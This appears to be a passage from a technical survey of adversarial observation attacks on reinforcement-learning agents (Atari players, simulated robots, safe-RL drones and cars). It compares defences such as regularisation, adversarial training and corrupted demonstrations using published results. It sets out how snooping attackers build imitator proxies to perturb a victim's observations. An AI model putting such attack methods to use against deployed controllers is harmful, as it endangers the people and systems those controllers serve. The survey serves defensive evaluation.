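Authentication protects frames only between the two devices that share the key. It doesn't stop someone from rearranging the scene in front of the camera, or compromised software from altering the numbers after the server has checked the frame. The mobile-robot trial by Fan and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the second kind of access. An attacker on the link can still block frames, so the controller needs a safe response to missing video, such as stopping.

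If the operator can't secure the observations, hiding the other signals only makes the attacker switch to a different proxy. The table starts with an attacker who overhears everything (SRA).

| Signals hidden | Level left | Best remaining proxy | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| rewards | SA | imitator | little change, but the attacker loses the timing method that needs all three signals |
| actions | SR | assessor in most games | the attacker needs larger changes for the same damage |
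| both | S | psychic | usually a weaker attack, but not in Breakout |

These effects are inferred from Inkawhich and colleagues' ranking of the proxies on four Atari games. They mention that encryption or private channels might hide some signals, but didn't test this as a defence. By their ranking, actions are more worth hiding than rewards. However, a victim with fixed weights doesn't need rewards, so an operator can often stop transmitting them without affecting how the victim acts.

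Hiding actions may also help less than the ranking suggests. The attacker can still see the movements that the actions cause, and Yamabe and colleagues' attack did almost as well without seeing actions, although it trained on the victim. On Walker2d and Hopper, two of the simulated robots, attacks that used an imitator did about as much damage as random noise, so denying the attacker an imitator would have helped the operator little.

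### Penalising sensitivity to small changes

Training on random noise hardened the Atari victims against noise but not against imitators. State-adversarial regularisation instead penalises the policy for changing its output under the worst small change to its input. Zhang and colleagues based it on a bound they proved in 2020. Under the strongest possible attack within the budget, the largest fall in the value of any state is at most

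α · maxₛ maxŝ D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (largest reward per step)

Here s is the true state, ŝ is any altered observation within the budget, and π(·|s) is the policy's distribution over actions. D is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

As a guarantee, the bound is very loose. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no state can be worth more than 100, but α is 19,802. The bound is informative only if no perturbation moves the action distribution by more than about 0.005. Its practical use is to suggest what training should penalise. For a PPO agent with continuous actions, the penalty is

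R = ½ Σₛ maxŝ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

where μ(s) is the average action in state s and C is the covariance of the actions, which measures how much they vary around that average. Training adds R to the usual loss, multiplied by a weight κ. Finding the maximum over ŝ amounts to attacking the current policy. Zhang and colleagues did this either with noisy gradient steps or by calculating an upper limit on how far the network's output could move.

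A DQN picks the action with the highest value, so its penalty is designed to keep that action's value above the others on every altered observation. The upper-limit method can also prove, for a particular frame, that no change within the budget will alter the action, whether the change comes from a snooper or any other attacker.

On the Atari game BankHeist, a full-access attack with an L∞ budget of 1/255 cut an ordinary DQN's score from 1,308 to 56, but cut a regularised agent's score only from 1,245 to 1,006. The snooping paper's Pong example used a budget of 0.03, nearly eight times as large, so these scores don't show how a regularised agent would perform against the snooping attacker.

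Some attacks work without recording the victim or keeping the changes to its input small. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier attacks that blur, rotate or brighten the image without using the victim's policy. Training an agent with a penalty for reacting to small pixel changes does not guarantee protection against these attacks.

### Training against an adversary

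Another defense is to attack the agent while it learns, but this can ruin the training. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a PPO agent on half its training steps, it earned a reward of 174 on Hopper when tested without an attack, compared with 3,168 for an agent trained normally.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary like the one in their strongest attack alongside the agent, updating each in turn. They argued that regularisation addresses only one source of weakness, the network's erratic response to small input changes, and that the policy itself can be fragile. They showed this with an agent that crossed a grid using exact lookup tables instead of a network. Shifting its observed position by just one square sent it into traps repeatedly. A controller with memory of past observations almost eliminated the problem, so the team also trained agents with LSTMs.

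The next table gives average rewards over 50 episodes for undefended agents and three kinds of defended agent. For the imitator attack, the team trained a new imitator for each agent. The last column gives the lowest reward under any of the six attacks tested.

| Task | Agent | No attack | Imitator attack | Worst of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | undefended | 7,117 | 1,637 | −660 |
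| HalfCheetah | regularised | 3,632 | 3,616 | 3,028 |
| HalfCheetah | learned adversary | 5,417 | 4,167 | 2,170 |
| HalfCheetah | adversary, memory and regularisation | 6,157 | 5,785 | 4,806 |
| Ant | undefended | 5,687 | 3,668 | −872 |
| Ant | regularised | 4,292 | 4,079 | 2,511 |
| Ant | learned adversary | 4,894 | 2,862 | 33 |
| Ant | adversary, memory and regularisation | 5,359 | 5,135 | 3,765 |
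| Walker2d | undefended | 4,472 | 2,786 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d | regularised | 4,487 | 3,928 | 2,908 |
| Walker2d | learned adversary | 3,138 | 2,571 | 2,213 |
| Walker2d | adversary, memory and regularisation | 3,842 | 3,742 | 3,239 |
| Hopper | undefended | 3,167 | 2,234 | 636 |
| Hopper | regularised | 3,705 | 2,509 | 1,076 |
| Hopper | learned adversary | 2,559 | 1,769 | 976 |
| Hopper | adversary, memory and regularisation | 3,291 | 2,857 | 1,772 |

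On HalfCheetah, the imitator attack reduced the regularised agent's reward by only 16 points, but without an attack that agent earned about half as much as the undefended one. If a snooper attacks a share p of episodes, the undefended agent averages 7,117 − 5,480p and the regularised agent 3,632 − 16p. The regularised agent therefore averages more only if p is above 64%. For the agent that combines all three defences, the threshold is 19%. An operator who worries about a single disastrous episode would accept a larger loss of average reward.

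### Why surviving a snooping attack proves little

Two HalfCheetah agents from the same tests were about equally robust to a snooper's imitator attack but differed widely under the worst attack. Under the imitator attack, an agent trained against a learned adversary kept 77% of its reward, and an agent with memory but no defence kept 73%. Under the worst attack, the first agent's reward fell to 2,170 and the second's to −886.

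The snooping score depends on the quality of the proxy as well as the robustness of the victim. An agent can score well because it ignores small changes, or because the imitator copied it badly. In the second case, a snooper with more recordings or a better network might succeed where the tester failed. On Ant, an agent with memory, trained against a learned adversary, kept 79% of its reward under the imitator attack and 13% under the worst attack.

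Values could also fall below those in the last column. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, split the attack into two parts. One part learns by trial and error which way to push the victim's choice of action, and the other uses the victim's network to find the observation that pushes that choice furthest in that direction. They report that this attack outperformed earlier ones across Atari games and simulated robots.

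Later tests in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) gave more mixed results. Against ordinary agents, the newer attack did more damage on Ant and Walker2d, while the older learned adversary did more on Hopper and HalfCheetah, so a tester should run both.

Li and colleagues also found that adversarial training reduced their agents' clean reward by 32% to 72% across the same four tasks, compared with 14% to 30% for the agents in the table that trained only against a learned adversary. They don't think this loss is inevitable, because one policy can in theory be both optimal and robust if perturbations are too small to change which action is best. In practice, a very strong adversary creates many mediocre policies that no small adjustment improves, and training gets stuck at one of them. Adjusting the adversary's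 strength during training improved both clean and attacked rewards.

Another risk is that the agent learns to resist only the adversary it trained with. In *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents trained against a specific adversary did poorly even under random perturbations, which are normally a weaker attack.

### Six hardened controllers

Fan and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of defences against an attacker who works from recordings. They attacked six hardened versions of their safe controllers, taken from *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. Three had trained under random noise or a full-access attack that raises the victim's reward or its safety cost. The other three had trained with a penalty on changes in the action distribution, each using a different method to choose the altered observation.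 The attacker retrained its models for each victim. The table gives the average safety cost per episode at a budget of 0.10.

| Victim | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| undefended | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| trained under reward-raising attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| trained under cost-raising attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| trained under random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
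| penalty, largest change in action | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| penalty, cost-raising observation | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| penalty, reward-raising observation | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded |

Training under attack helped far more against noise than against the demonstration-based attack. On CarCircle, it reduced the cost under noise from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, but the cost under the demonstration-based attack stayed between 65 and 72.

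On DroneRun, the damage from the attack rose to between 108 and 259 after the training. The attack on the undefended drone was unusually weak because it relied on a poor surrogate, and the surrogates may have suited the hardened drones better. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the training made the drones more fragile.

The penalty with cost-raising observations worked best, cutting the CarCircle cost by a factor of about 120. Poor transfer explains only part of that reduction, because the cost was still just 7.5 when Fan and colleagues used the victim's own gradients. But regularisation again had a drawback. On DroneRun, clean return fell from 1,137 to 553, so some of the improvement there may come from the drone flying more cautiously.

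Fan and colleagues excluded one regularised drone because its clean return was close to zero. According to Liu and colleagues, who trained these controllers, this can happen because the reward-raising attack picks observations that resemble highly rewarding states. The penalty then forces the agent to act in those states as it does in ordinary ones, so it never learns to exploit them.

In Liu and colleagues' own tests, the defences ranked in the opposite order. They used full-access attacks with a budget of 0.05 and averaged the results over five agents of each kind. The comparison below is for CarCircle, and only the ranking within each column matters.

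| Victim | Demonstration-based attack, budget 0.10 | Worse of two full-access attacks, budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| undefended | 96.8 | 89.2 |
| trained under cost-raising attack | 65.1 | 9.0 |
| penalty, cost-raising observation | 0.8 | 91.1 |

The budget may be one reason for the reversal. The controllers trained with a budget of 0.05 on CarCircle and 0.025 on the drone tasks, so Fan and colleagues' attack was two to four times larger than any they had trained against. It was also a new kind of attack for these controllers, whereas Liu and colleagues tested the adversarially trained agents against the same two attacks that they used in training. Fan and colleagues tested only one agent per defence and task, so chance could account for some of the difference. The cost of 0.8 shows that this controller resisted one attack, but similar controllers failed badly against another at half the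 budget.

An attacker can still use recordings of an unhardened controller to attack a hardened one. In 40 of 54 conditions, attacks based on such recordings did more damage to the hardened victims than noise did. Against three of the nine adversarially trained victims, they did more damage at every budget than attacks based on recordings of the victim itself. This fits Korkmaz's finding that adversarially trained Atari agents still have some of the weaknesses of ordinary ones.

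A wider safety margin worked well in one case, the CarRun task. Controllers trained with FOCOPS, another safe-learning algorithm, drove more slowly and gave up 7% to 15% of their return when not under attack. They broke no rules at attack budgets up to 0.10, even when the attacker had their gradients. At 0.20, their safety cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the usual controller. Liu and colleagues' theory is consistent with this, since its upper limit on the harm from an attack shrinks as the chance of entering an unsafe state in one step falls. Slower driving is also easier to understand and check than a penalty inside a training algorithm.

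### Spoiling the recordings

An organisation could corrupt its demonstrations before publishing them. Fan and colleagues tried five ways of corrupting the 20 recorded episodes. They added noise to the observations at two strengths, added noise to the actions, or replaced 25% or 50% of the episodes with episodes from a random policy. They then retrained the attacker's models on the corrupted data and attacked the original victim at three budgets.

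| Task | Attack cost as a multiple of the cost with clean recordings |
|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.71 to 1.25 |
| DroneCircle | 0.15 to 0.70 in 14 of 15 conditions |
| DroneRun | 0.16 to 25 |

On DroneRun, corrupting the recordings made the attack 2.4 to 25 times as damaging at the two smaller budgets. The attack was very weak there with clean recordings, so it had plenty of room to improve.

Corruption increased errors in the attacker's dynamics model and surrogate by up to a factor of 100, but the constraint score became more accurate on CarCircle. Its AUROC, which measures how well it separates two classes of state (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.75 to between 0.82 and 0.90. The attacker also still had clean data from its training environment. A snooper has no such environment and might suffer more from corrupted recordings, but Fan and colleagues didn't test that case.

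On DroneCircle, where corruption did weaken the attack, it also made the data much less useful to honest users. A policy trained to imitate the clean demonstrations earned a return of 740, while those trained on the corrupted versions earned between −6 and 387.

The defence applies only to data the owner can edit before release. Someone who taps a live link records the signals the victim is using, so adding noise to them would disturb the victim too. The operator would have to change the victim's behaviour instead. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, did this by training two policies together and picking one at random for each episode. An observer who doesn't know which policy is running learns the average of the two. Training rewards the pair for doing the task well and penalises it when this average does well.

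In a test on a 10 × 10 grid where each step before reaching the goal deducts one point, an optimal policy scored −9 on average, the protected pair −15.27 and the copy −45.18, even though the copy had learned from a million steps. The pair lost about 70% more points than an optimal policy, and the copy lost about three times as many as the pair.

A snooper can still use a copy that fails at the task, as long as its gradient points in a harmful direction. Zhan and colleagues didn't test whether their copies would still yield useful perturbations. An imitator with a memory, like the one Zhao and colleagues built, might also infer from the first few moves which policy is running and copy each policy separately.
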